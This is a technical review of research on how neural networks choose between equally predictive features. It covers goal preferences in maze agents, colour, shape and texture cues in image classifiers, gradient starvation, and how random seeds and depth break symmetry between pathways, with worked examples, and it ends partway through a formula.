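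Brown and Young also worked out the lowest error a model could reach if it treated an object's value as the sum of a colour value and a shape value. They fitted ten feature values directly to each agent's observed choices, which gave an error of 0.125. When fitted to all the agents, latent policy gradients has an error of 0.151, about 89% of the way from uninformed guessing to that limit. It identifies the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. This falls to 79.03% when the comparison ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

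The model that uses only the last stage does much worse, which confirms that early goals matter. Their order matters far less, since a model that is given both goals but not which came first has an error of 0.155, against 0.153 for the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation, and that their formula may not fully capture these effects. The worked example suggests one reason the difference is small. Order has no effect on agents with a single goal or two unrelated goals, and even when two goals share a feature, that feature ends with the same value in either order. Including order helped more in the harder test, where the models had data only from single-stage agents and had to predict two-stage ones.

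After being fitted to agents trained without distractors, the method also predicted the preferences of agents trained with them, with an error of 0.154. In the model, a distractor's features lose value in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, red gains less value than the cross shape, as it should when colour no longer identifies the goal.

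### One seed per history

Brown and Young ran each training history with only one seed, so their results show how preferences change between histories but not how much they vary between seeds on the same history. They suggest that having so many related histories serves a similar purpose to repeating runs. This is reasonable for averages, since one odd agent has little effect on the average score of red across many histories.

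The prediction errors loosely indicate how much the seed matters. If the seed had mostly determined the agents' preferences, no formula based on training history could have predicted them this well. This assumes the agents had different seeds. If they all shared one, they also shared their initial weights, and the strong preference for crosses might partly come from those weights. The gap between the model's error of 0.151 and the limit of 0.125 could include seed effects as well as mistakes in the model, and only repeated runs could separate the two.

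A single training run can hide how much an image classifier's preferences depend on its seed. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of the image classifier Inception that differed only in their seeds. They tested whether each copy matched an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. On a set of 50 tests, the copies chose shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, although their classification accuracy was nearly identical. That standard deviation is only two or three tests out of 50, so the seed affected how strongly the copies preferred shape, but they still usually chose it.

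### Why shape here and colour in the earlier maze

Langosco and colleagues found that their agents followed colour, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that behaviour to colour channels. Brown and Young, whose agents mostly followed shape, attribute this to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it, and they cite earlier work on image classifiers.

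That work gives limited support to a general preference for shape. Ritter and colleagues attribute their networks' preference partly to how the ImageNet training images are labelled. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained networks on categories they had defined by shape. Before training, their convolutional network matched objects by colour 42% of the time, by shape 38% and by texture 20%. When they defined the categories by colour instead, networks learned a preference for colour, and needed less data to learn it.

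Other experiments point towards colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, a simple readout could recover colour from the networks' internal activity much better than shape, and colour had also been easier to recover before training. The training method matters too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its normal accuracy when small patches of an image were scrambled, which destroys local shape, while one trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

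The yellow-line agents also used convolutional networks, so the network type alone cannot explain why the two mazes gave different results. The mazes differ in several ways, and no experiment has varied these one at a time, so any explanation is conjecture.

Resolution may explain part of the difference, since objects in the original maze could be as small as a few pixels, while Brown and Young's squares are always 16 pixels across. But in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, a square is about 13 pixels across, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

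The design of the objects may matter more. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label equally well. The network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels. A gem probably covers more pixels than a thin line, so some of the apparent preference for yellow could be a preference for the larger object. Brown and Young tested every shape in every colour, so their comparison is less vulnerable to this problem.

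The colour of the floor could also matter. On the black floors of the earlier maze, an agent that relied on one colour channel could miss a line of another colour. The walls in Brown and Young's maze are black, so the floor must be lighter. If it is white, a red cross and a blue cross both look dark in the green channel, so an agent could recognise the shape in either colour.

Finally, the two groups used different convolutional networks. The first layer of Brown and Young's network processes patches of 8 by 8 pixels, large enough to cover a quarter of an object, which might make a cross easy to detect. Training that network on the yellow line with several seeds would show whether the network or the objects caused the different results.

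## Image classifiers given equally predictive cues

Equally predictive features are easier to study in image classifiers, because an experimenter can compose every training image and decide exactly which features, or cues, a network could use to predict the label. Classifiers trained on several perfectly predictive cues mostly learn the same one whatever the seed, whereas a new seed could switch a maze agent from one colour channel to another.

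### Four cues and one winner

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) borrows its design from a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule such as colour or shape. Each image shows a simple symbol on a black background. In the training images, the symbol's colour, size, shape and orientation always change together. One class might contain only small red squares at one angle, and another only large green ellipses at a different angle. A network can therefore label every training image correctly using any one of the four cues.

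With three classes and four cues there are 81 combinations. Training includes only three of them, while the test uses all 81. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network on each cue by counting how often its answer matched the class the cue indicated. A network that follows colour alone scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues, which agree with colour a third of the time by chance.

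The researchers trained three kinds of network: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained each kind ten times, with different initial weights each time. Colour scored near 100% for all three. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at the 33.3% floor on every other cue, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The scores varied little between runs. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks used size instead.

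The result was less extreme on photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. Every kind of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The fully connected network varied somewhat more from run to run, but the ranking stayed the same. No single cue accounted for the networks' perfect scores on faces like those in training, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had also found an unlabelled cue.

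The test symbols come from the same dataset as the training symbols, so each cue is as visible in the test as it was in training. The objection that a cue-conflict test may make one cue harder to see than the other is therefore weak here.

### Why colour wins

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to how many settings of a network's weights solve the task with each cue. All possible settings form a space with one dimension per weight. Some regions of this space contain networks that classify by colour, and others contain networks that classify by shape or orientation, all with perfect training scores. The seed sets where in this space training starts, so the chance that a run learns colour is the share of starting points from which training leads to a colour region.

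To estimate these shares, the researchers needed networks that followed the unpopular cues, which ordinary training almost never produces. They created these networks by training on all the combinations, labelled by the cue they wanted the network to follow. They then added random noise to the finished weights, trained again, and checked whether the network returned to the same cue. Colour networks returned to colour even after a lot of noise. Networks that followed the other cues drifted towards colour as the noise increased, and the orientation networks did so at the lowest noise levels.

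They also traced a curved path through the space from a colour network to an orientation network, keeping the training loss near zero all the way. Every network along the path does the training task equally well. Most of them classified by colour, and only those near the orientation end classified by orientation.

The proposed explanation for the larger colour regions is that colour is a simpler rule. Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's simplicity by shrinking ResNet20 until it could no longer learn the cue with under 1% training error.

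| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's preferences | Rank by resistance to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

According to earlier theory, the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights computes a particular function f is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Each extra bit of description lowers this bound by the same factor, so complicated functions should be very rare.

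The account fits the cues at the top and bottom of the ranking better than those in the middle, since size and shape swap places between the columns. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it describes weights picked at random, whereas training moves them in a definite direction. Colour might win because training finds it sooner, even if its regions were no larger. The noise experiment can't separate these explanations, because it retrains the network after each disturbance. The claim that a new seed rarely changes the winner here rests more firmly on the ten runs per architecture than on either explanation.

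### What becomes of the unused cue

A network that classifies images by colour may still represent shape internally. Hermann and Lampinen fitted readouts to their networks' internal activity. If a readout can identify the shape in new images, that activity contains information about shape, whether or not the network uses it.

Hermann and Lampinen's images combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. When both cues in a pair predicted the label, colour was easier to read from the trained network than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture. In some layers, the less readable cue was harder to read than in an untrained network, so training had partly erased a useful predictor, though such cues rarely disappeared altogether. In each pair, the cue that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read before, which suggests a way to forecast which cue a network will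 favour without training it. However, they report using the same weight initialisations across experiments, so this ranking provides little evidence about the effect of random seeds.

In another experiment, the input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. A network could compute an easy feature from the first half with a weighted sum, but the hard feature in the second half required an exclusive-or, a rule that depends on whether two values differ. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network relied more on the easy feature even when that one matched only 80% of the time, which made its predictions less accurate. The readout could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that were using it. Shape probably remains easier to recover because an untrained network already carries some information about it, whereas a network has to learn to compute the exclusive-or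 during training.

The order of learning contributes to this imbalance. In experiments described in *Representation biases* (2025), the gap between the two features in the network's internal activity narrowed when networks learned the hard feature first, but learning order did not fully explain the gap.

These findings complicate attempts to infer a network's goal by looking inside it. Being able to decode shape from a network's activations does not show that shape affects its answer, and a difference between two runs' internal representations does not mean that they follow different cues. Hermann and Lampinen compared how pairs of networks represented the same images, using a correlation that equals 1 when the patterns of similarity match exactly. The average was 0.624 for pairs trained to classify shape and 0.408 for pairs trained to classify texture, although both networks in each pair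 had learned the same task.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two together. Scimeca and colleagues made all four cues equally predictive, but colour was still far more available than orientation.

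To vary the two independently, Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature. The sign of the core number gave the correct label 90% of the time. They turned each number into a pattern of 100 inputs, multiplied the pattern by a chosen strength, and added the two patterns. Raising a feature's strength makes it more available without making it more informative.

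They trained networks on 3,200 examples, then presented 900 combinations of the two numbers and checked which number the networks' answers followed. They measured shortcut bias, which compares a network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, and averaged it over ten runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means that the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best possible classifier does.

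When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, they relied on it too much even when it was right only 85% of the time. One plotted network had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Purely linear networks had little bias, so the effect depends on the nonlinear steps that let a network learn complicated functions.

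The same paper uses several approximations to derive a rule for the trade-off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network leans towards the stronger feature if that feature also has the larger product a × μ, where a is a feature's strength and μ is the distance of its average value from zero in each class. μ rises with predictivity, from about 1.04 at 85% to about 1.28 at 90%. A feature with 85% predictivity would therefore need to be at least about 1.24 times as strong as one with 90% for the network to lean towards it. If the predictivities are equal, the network leans towards the stronger feature, though only slightly when the difference in strength is small. The rule doesn't include the random seed, so it can't be used to calculate how small the difference must be before chance determines which feature the network favours.

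Availability is hard to define outside such artificial data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the same two terms and notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. The definition also risks being circular, because if "available" just means "what the network ends up learning", it can't explain why the network learned it. Measurements taken before training avoid this problem, such as the size of an object in pixels, the accuracy of a readout from an untrained network, or the number of parameters a cue needs. Still, availability and predictivity may not be fully separable. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the correct label.

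More training data does not necessarily help a less available cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The cost of a rule is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. If two cues both predict perfectly, D is zero for both, and the simpler cue is cheaper however large N becomes. If the complex cue predicts slightly better, it wins once there are enough examples. Suppose it takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.01 bits per example. It becomes the cheaper rule after 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and networks changed features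 in the order it predicted. An exact tie is thus a special case, because no amount of the same data can overturn the advantage of the simpler cue.

### Tests on newer vision models

The symbol and string experiments used small networks trained from scratch. Many current systems start from a network already trained on a huge collection of images, which could change which cues it learns easily. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. They laid a faint texture over each photograph, different for each class, so that the object and the texture each identified the label.

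They passed the photographs through seven fixed representations and fitted a simple classifier to each. One representation was the raw pixels, and the others came from pretrained networks, including DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The classifier got every ordinary test image right, but when object and texture disagreed, its answer matched the texture 85.5% of the time and the object 11.4%. When the classifier was fitted to data whose textures matched the labels only at chance level, its answer matched the object 56.9% of the time. The pretrained networks had therefore kept much of the information about the object, but the classifier still favored texture, the easier cue, when both were equally predictive.

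Park and colleagues also trained two convolutional networks from scratch on the same material, with three seeds each. When texture and object predicted the label equally well, the networks classified an average of 100.0% of conflict images by texture. All six runs must therefore have reached that figure, so the seed made no difference.

Earlier training also made little lasting difference. Some networks were first trained on images whose textures matched the labels only at chance level, after which they classified 6.8% of conflict images by texture. After one pass through data with perfectly predictive textures, that figure rose to 82.7%, and after 48 passes it reached 100.0%. Brown and Young's maze agents, by contrast, kept strong preferences from an earlier goal. The texture may have been so easy to use that it displaced what the networks had learned before.

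Pretraining can still change which cue is easy. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude a few labelled examples in a prompt, without retraining them. A model might be told that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then asked to name a yellow cube. The models generally classified by shape, whereas the small networks trained on symbols classified by colour. The preference for shape was usually stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. Mentioning a feature first in a description made the models more likely to use it. The size and sometimes the direction of these effects varied by model and task.

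Vision-language models can also favour a cue that small networks would find difficult. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested several such models on colour words printed in a different colour, and they overwhelmingly followed the word. Reading is far more complicated than detecting a colour, but these models had already learned to read. In more varied pictures, one of the models, CLIP, followed the word on signs full of text and the colour when it stood out more, so availability depends on the image as well as the network.

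Researchers still disagree about which cue convolutional networks rely on most in ordinary photographs. Scrambling small patches hurts a standard ResNet-50 more than removing texture does, which seemed to show that the network relies more on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that scrambling may destroy more of the information that separates the categories. When they matched the two kinds of damage on a measure of that information, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from distorted shape. However, they also replaced the scrambling with a smoother distortion, which could account for part of the reversal.

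### When a seed can decide

Two equally predictive features are not necessarily equally likely to be learned. If one is much easier to extract, the differences between seeds are too small to change the outcome, as with colour and orientation in the symbol images. The seed can affect which one is learned only when the two are about equally easy to extract, as the red and green channels were for the maze agents trained on black backgrounds.

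Another possible example comes from Park and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. After training with perfectly predictive textures, a small attention-based network classified 48.0% of images with conflicting cues by digit and 40.1% by texture. A convolutional network with the same training history classified 90.1% by texture. The attention network's average could mean that every run was divided between the cues, or that some runs followed the digit and others the texture. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the scores of individual runs.

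Whether runs agree can also depend on how finely the test divides the cues. All of Scimeca and colleagues' networks relied on colour, but a network can tell red, green and blue apart using any two of the three colour channels. Networks that use different pairs would give identical answers on those colours but might disagree about a yellow symbol, much as the first hundred maze agents agreed in one test and disagreed in another.

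## How a small initial difference decides between equal features

A network starts training with random weights, so by chance it responds slightly more strongly to one feature than to another. If both features predict the label equally well and are equally available, this may be the only difference between them. Training can turn this slight difference into a strong preference for one feature. A model with only two different weights shows how this happens.

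### Two paths and a shared error

Suppose a network has two paths, A and B, from input to output, and each path receives a different feature. The two features are like the red and green colour channels, either of which a maze agent can use to find a yellow line. During training, both features always have the same value x, which is 1 or −1, and the network should output x.

Each path has L layers. Every layer multiplies its input by a weight w, which is the same throughout the path, so the whole path multiplies its feature by u = w^L. The network adds the results of the two paths. Its loss is half the square of the error:

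½(1 − u_A − u_B)²

The loss is zero whenever the contributions u_A and u_B add up to 1, so the network could fit every training example perfectly by using both features equally or by relying on path A alone.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss. If one layer's weight rises slightly, the path's contribution rises by that amount times the weights of the other L − 1 layers, which is w^(L−1). The loss then falls in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − u_A − u_B. With very small steps, each weight therefore changes at the rate

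dw/dt = w^(L−1) × (1 − u_A − u_B)

The remaining error is the same for both paths, so only the factor w^(L−1) can make one path grow faster than the other.

Suppose the seed gives path A a starting weight of 0.11 and path B a starting weight of 0.10. With one layer, both weights grow equally fast and the gap stays at 0.01. With two layers, each weight grows in proportion to its own size, so the ratio of the weights stays at 1.1. The ratio of the contributions stays at 1.1², or 1.21, and path A ends up contributing about 55% of the total.

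With three layers, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square. In both paths, 1/w then falls at a rate equal to the remaining error, so the difference between 1/w_B and 1/w_A stays at its initial value of 10 − 9.09 = 0.91. The contributions add up to 1 when w_A reaches about 0.953 and w_B about 0.511, and cubing these gives shares of 87% and 13%.

| Layers | What stays constant | Final shares from 0.11 and 0.10 | Final shares from 0.011 and 0.010 |
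|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w_A − w_B | 50.5% and 49.5% | 50.05% and 49.95% |
| 2 | w_A / w_B | 54.8% and 45.2% | 54.8% and 45.2% |
| 3 | 1/w_B − 1/w_A | 86.7% and 13.3% | 99.9% and 0.1% |
| 4 | 1/w_B² − 1/w_A² | 99.7% and 0.3% | Over 99.99% and under 0.01% |

In the three-layer case, the remaining error is close to 1 early in training, so 1/w falls by about 1 per unit of time in both paths. In path A, 1/w starts at 9.09 and takes about 8 units of time to reach 1. In path B, it starts at 10 and has fallen to about 1.9 by then, so the weight is about 0.52 and the path contributes 0.14. Little error remains at that point, so path B hardly grows any further.

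Starting weights ten times smaller make the outcome more extreme. The values of 1/w are now 90.9 for path A and 100 for path B. When path A's value falls to 1, path A has finished learning, but path B's value is still about 10 and its contribution is only 0.001. Path A's starting weight is still only 10% larger than path B's. Depth and small initial weights can therefore turn a small chance difference into a nearly exclusive choice of one path.

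Another seed could give path B the larger starting weight, and the shares would swap. Over many seeds, the average preference would be zero, even though almost every run would have a strong one. Exchanging the two features would leave the training recipe unchanged, so neither can dominate in more runs than the other on average. If one feature is stronger, more frequent or simpler, the exchange does change the recipe, and training may favor one feature across seeds.

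The model also shows how a cue-conflict test can exaggerate a preference. If feature A is 1 and feature B is −1, the network outputs u_A − u_B, which is about 0.10 with two layers and 0.73 with three. Both outputs are positive, so a test that recorded only the sign would show a complete preference for feature A in both networks. But a little noise could reverse the sign in the two-layer network.

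### Early accidents and wide networks

The two-path model simplifies one that Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) analysed in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*. In their networks, each path contains layers of many units and both paths receive the same input. A feature is a pattern that links inputs to outputs, and either path can learn it. They calculated the outcome from 100 random starting points for paths with 2, 3, 8 and 13 layers. With more layers, more of the starting points ended with one path carrying nearly the whole feature.

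Shi and colleagues call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The equations treat the two paths alike, yet a small initial difference between them grows into a large one. Both paths in their networks receive the same input, so the output is the same whichever path carries the feature. The choice of path affects behaviour only when the paths receive different features, as in the example above.

Their analysis also shows that chance matters less in very wide layers, where the random differences between the paths average out. In the limit of infinite width, the paths share every feature evenly. Smaller random differences at the start also gave more even results. In their equations, only the last layer's weight starts near zero and the others start near 1, so reducing the random part makes the paths more alike. In the table, by contrast, dividing both weights by ten still leaves one 10% larger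 than the other.

The result also depends on the assumption that all the layers of a path have the same weight. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) finds that, in a network with two hidden neurons, one pathway can finish learning before the other begins if the weights within a pathway start out unbalanced between layers. A network with only two layers of weights can therefore favour one pathway much more strongly than the 55% to 45% split in the table.

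Large starting weights can remove the effect. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) compares networks whose starting weights differ in size. The training loss falls in stages as different pathways learn when the weights start small, but it falls quickly and smoothly when they start large, and the pathways do not race in this way.

Accidents early in training can have the same effect as a difference in the starting weights. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, temporarily stopped one of two paths from learning, to imitate experiments in which covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life caused permanent loss of vision in that eye. Each simulated path had four layers of 100 units each. When they blocked path B for the first 150 epochs (passes through the training data), path A learned all the features. Path B did not recover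 its share after the block ended, because little error remained for it to correct.

A block of the same length from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference. By then the paths had learned the features in equal shares, as the result for wide layers would suggest. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned. Kleinman and colleagues also found that a short early block had a larger effect in deeper networks.

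This experiment supports the idea that the first few thousand mazes could influence a maze agent more than the millions that follow. It does not measure seed sensitivity, because changing a seed does not switch off half a network.

### Larger steps can restore the balance

All these calculations assume very small gradient steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that larger steps can reverse the outcome.

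The reason is the shape of the loss around each solution. If the loss curves steeply, a large step overshoots the bottom and lands on the opposite slope. When the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, each overshoot is larger than the last and training cannot settle there. In the two-path model, the curvature at a solution is

L × (u_A^(2−2/L) + u_B^(2−2/L))

With three layers, the curvature is 3 if one path contributes everything and about 2.38 if the paths contribute equally. Training can settle at the one-path solution only if the step size is below about 0.67, but it can settle at the even split with step sizes up to about 0.84. With two layers, the curvature is 2 for every split, so large steps do not favour an even split.

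Kim and Lee trained two paths of 20 layers each. With small steps, the path with the slightly larger starting weights took over. With large steps, that path also took over at first, but the network then began to overshoot. An update that raised the weights and one that lowered them no longer cancelled out, and the difference between the paths shrank over each pair of steps until the curvature was low enough for training to settle. With intermediate step sizes, training stopped at a partly balanced solution. They found the same change from one dominant path to two balanced ones in a small nonlinear network.

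This result applies to exact ties, where the paths differ only in their starting weights. Kim and Lee also tested the effect of a bias by giving the paths different numbers of layers. With small steps, the shorter path learns faster and dominates regardless of the seed. Large steps moved some of the signal to the longer path, but the shorter one still carried more.

If each path received a different feature, large steps should make runs with different seeds more alike, because every run would use both features. Kim and Lee did not test this, as both of their paths receive the same input. The maze results are compatible with this prediction, since many agents trained on a yellow line in black mazes had no strong preference between red and green. But wide layers or large initial weights could also have produced that result.

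The useful step size has an upper limit. Too large a step can push the dominant path's weights past zero, after which the analysis no longer applies. Kim and Lee suggest this may be one reason it helps to start training with small steps and increase them later.

### Gradient starvation

Features in real data are rarely exactly equal. If feature B's values in the two-path model are a times as large as feature A's, then with three layers, 1/w falls a times as fast in path B, where w is the path's starting weight. Path B therefore needs roughly 1/(a × w) units of time. If feature B is 5% stronger, path B needs about 9.5 units and path A still finishes first, in about 9.1. If feature B is twice as strong, path B needs only 5, and path A would need more than twice path B's starting weight to finish first. The random seed can therefore decide between features of nearly equal strength, but a large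 difference in strength will usually outweigh it.

Gradient starvation also follows from a shared error. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is positive when the answer is correct and grows as the network becomes more confident. The example's pull on every weight contains the factor

1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.007 when the margin is 5. Suppose a network has learned to use colour and reaches a margin of 5 on every image. Shape is just as informative as before, but the gradient for learning it is now about 75 times weaker. The gradient never falls to zero, so the network can still learn shape, but very slowly.

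The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which considers one feature present in every example of a class and another present in only some of them. The more frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. They approximate a very wide network by a linear function of its weights and split its training data into features. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 and z₂* the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

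dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that making feature 1 stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature 2 when the same examples contain both features and feature 1 is the stronger one. In an illustration with two data points, they kept the strength of feature 2 at 2 and raised the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6, and the response to feature 2 fell. When both strengths were 2, the equations separated and neither feature affected the other.

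The theorem therefore explains why a recipe would neglect the weaker feature in every run, but not why two runs of the same recipe would choose differently. Its simplified network also has a single best solution, because the training loss penalizes large weights, so the starting weights cannot change where training ends.

Their main demonstration uses points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A point's horizontal and vertical positions both carry information about its class. In the first version, no straight line separates the crescents, and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both positions. Pezeshki and colleagues then moved the crescents slightly apart, leaving a gap of 0.1. The horizontal position alone was now enough, and the network ignored the vertical one. Its boundary ran very close to the points, although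 a curved boundary would have left much more room. The result was the same with longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture or several standard methods for preventing overfitting.

One change did work. Ordinary training often penalises large weights, but this change penalised large outputs instead, adding (λ/2) × ŷ² to the loss for each example, where ŷ is the network's output and λ sets the size of the penalty. Becoming more confident about examples the network already classifies correctly then lowers the loss by less, so training favours learning another feature more than it did before. With this penalty, the network learned a curved boundary again.

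They also tested the penalty on coloured digits. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, while the digit's shape was right 75% of the time in both. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test and one with the penalty scored 68.4%. They tuned the settings on the test images, so the 68.4% is optimistic. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. So the penalised network had also learned colour, but it relied on colour less than the ordinary network did when shape was available.

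The standard deviation over ten runs was about one percentage point for each network, so the seed hardly mattered here. This is expected when one feature is both easier to learn and more predictive in training.

### Different seeds, different parts of a car

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain why networks that differ only in their seeds can learn different features. They wanted to understand why averaging the outputs of several such networks often improves accuracy considerably, even though each network already classifies all its training images correctly and all of them score about the same on new images.

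Their explanation is that many images contain several features, each of which would be enough to identify the class. A car has headlights and wheels, for example, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels. In their thought experiment, 80% of the images in a class contain both of its features, 10% contain only the first and 10% contain only the second.

Suppose a network begins to learn headlights slightly faster than wheels. It soon correctly classifies every car with visible headlights, or 90% of the total. Those images then contribute almost no gradient, including the 80% that also show wheels. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn wheels from, so it memorises those images by their random details. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

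The starting weights determine which feature the network learns, and in the thought experiment each feature has a 0.5 probability of being learned. Gradient starvation also occurs here, but neither feature has an advantage.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network and many classes, each with two features. Let μ be the share of images in which one feature is missing or very faint. With high probability, a single network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new images. For nearly every class, the random starting weights determine which of the two features the network learns. With 100 classes, there would be about 2^100 possible combinations, all with almost the same accuracy. The average of a few networks misclassifies at most 0.001μ of new images, because for every class some of the networks have learned each feature.

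The mathematics resembles that of the two-path model. In the paper's network, a neuron's response to a faint match is proportional to the fourth power of the match. The match therefore grows at a rate proportional to its cube, just as the weights do in a four-layer path. A neuron that begins slightly closer to one feature soon moves far ahead in learning it. The proof also shows that even when one feature is consistently somewhat stronger than the other, the starting weights can reverse the order in which the network learns them.

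In one experiment, they trained ten copies of a residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy averaged 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, but averaging the ten networks' outputs raised it to 81.1%. They then trained ten new networks to imitate those averaged outputs. These scored 78.9% on average, and combining them raised accuracy only to 80.4%. This fits the account, since combining networks would help less if each had already learned most of the features.

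The evidence is indirect, because averaging can help whenever networks make different mistakes, whatever the reason. To address this, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on artificial data in which no class had several features that were each enough to identify it. Those networks' accuracy varied more from run to run, but averaging them did not help. They also made heat maps of the image regions that ten networks used to recognise cars, and different networks used different parts. The maps are more direct evidence about features, but they cover only a few pictures.

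In the thought experiment, 20% of the images separate the two features, and the network still learns only one. But in CoinRun, separating the features in 2% of the training levels had a large effect. This may be partly because a classifier that sees the same images many times can memorise the exceptions, which is much harder for an agent that keeps meeting new levels.

### When every seed learns the shortcut

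*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case in which the features are far from equal. Each example is a list of inputs that are either 1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, which is the exclusive-or rule. The third input equals the label in almost every example, and the rest are noise. A network can use the third input directly, but it has to combine the first two.

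The proof covers a two-layer network that trains on large random batches of fresh examples. In a very short first phase, the neurons' weights on the third input take on signs that make it useful for predicting the label. Those weights then grow exponentially and dominate all the others. Once the network classifies most examples with a large margin, learning slows down and the exclusive-or rule remains suppressed.

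As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and 0% where it does not. The training data would be enough for the network to learn the exclusive-or rule if the third input were uninformative.

The probability of this outcome over the starting weights and random batches approaches 1, so almost every seed produces a network that follows the shortcut. In Allen-Zhu and Li's thought experiment, by contrast, the seeds divide evenly. In both results one feature removes the gradient for another, but only the result about equal features implies that the outcome depends on the seed.

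The proof applies only if the share of examples in which the shortcut fails shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that if this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the exclusive-or rule while keeping the shortcut, with separate groups of neurons handling the two features.

Batch size can also shift the bias. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours a "core" feature that always gives the right answer. In their experiment with coloured digits, networks learned colour first and digit shape later. Smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

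This does not necessarily contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose networks learn the shortcut from random batches. Their theorem requires fairly large batches and a shortcut that almost never fails, and it describes the network after limited training. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains one subnetwork for the shortcut and another for the core feature, and study which one training favours in the long run. This assumption leaves out the stage in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof at which the shortcut suppresses the core feature.

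### Too little capacity for every direction

In the two-path model, the network could have used both features equally with no loss, but training led it to use them unequally. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) describes a case where even the best possible model has to favour some features over others that are equally good.

Suppose a model has to measure how similar two directions in space are. The cosine of the angle between them is

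x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃

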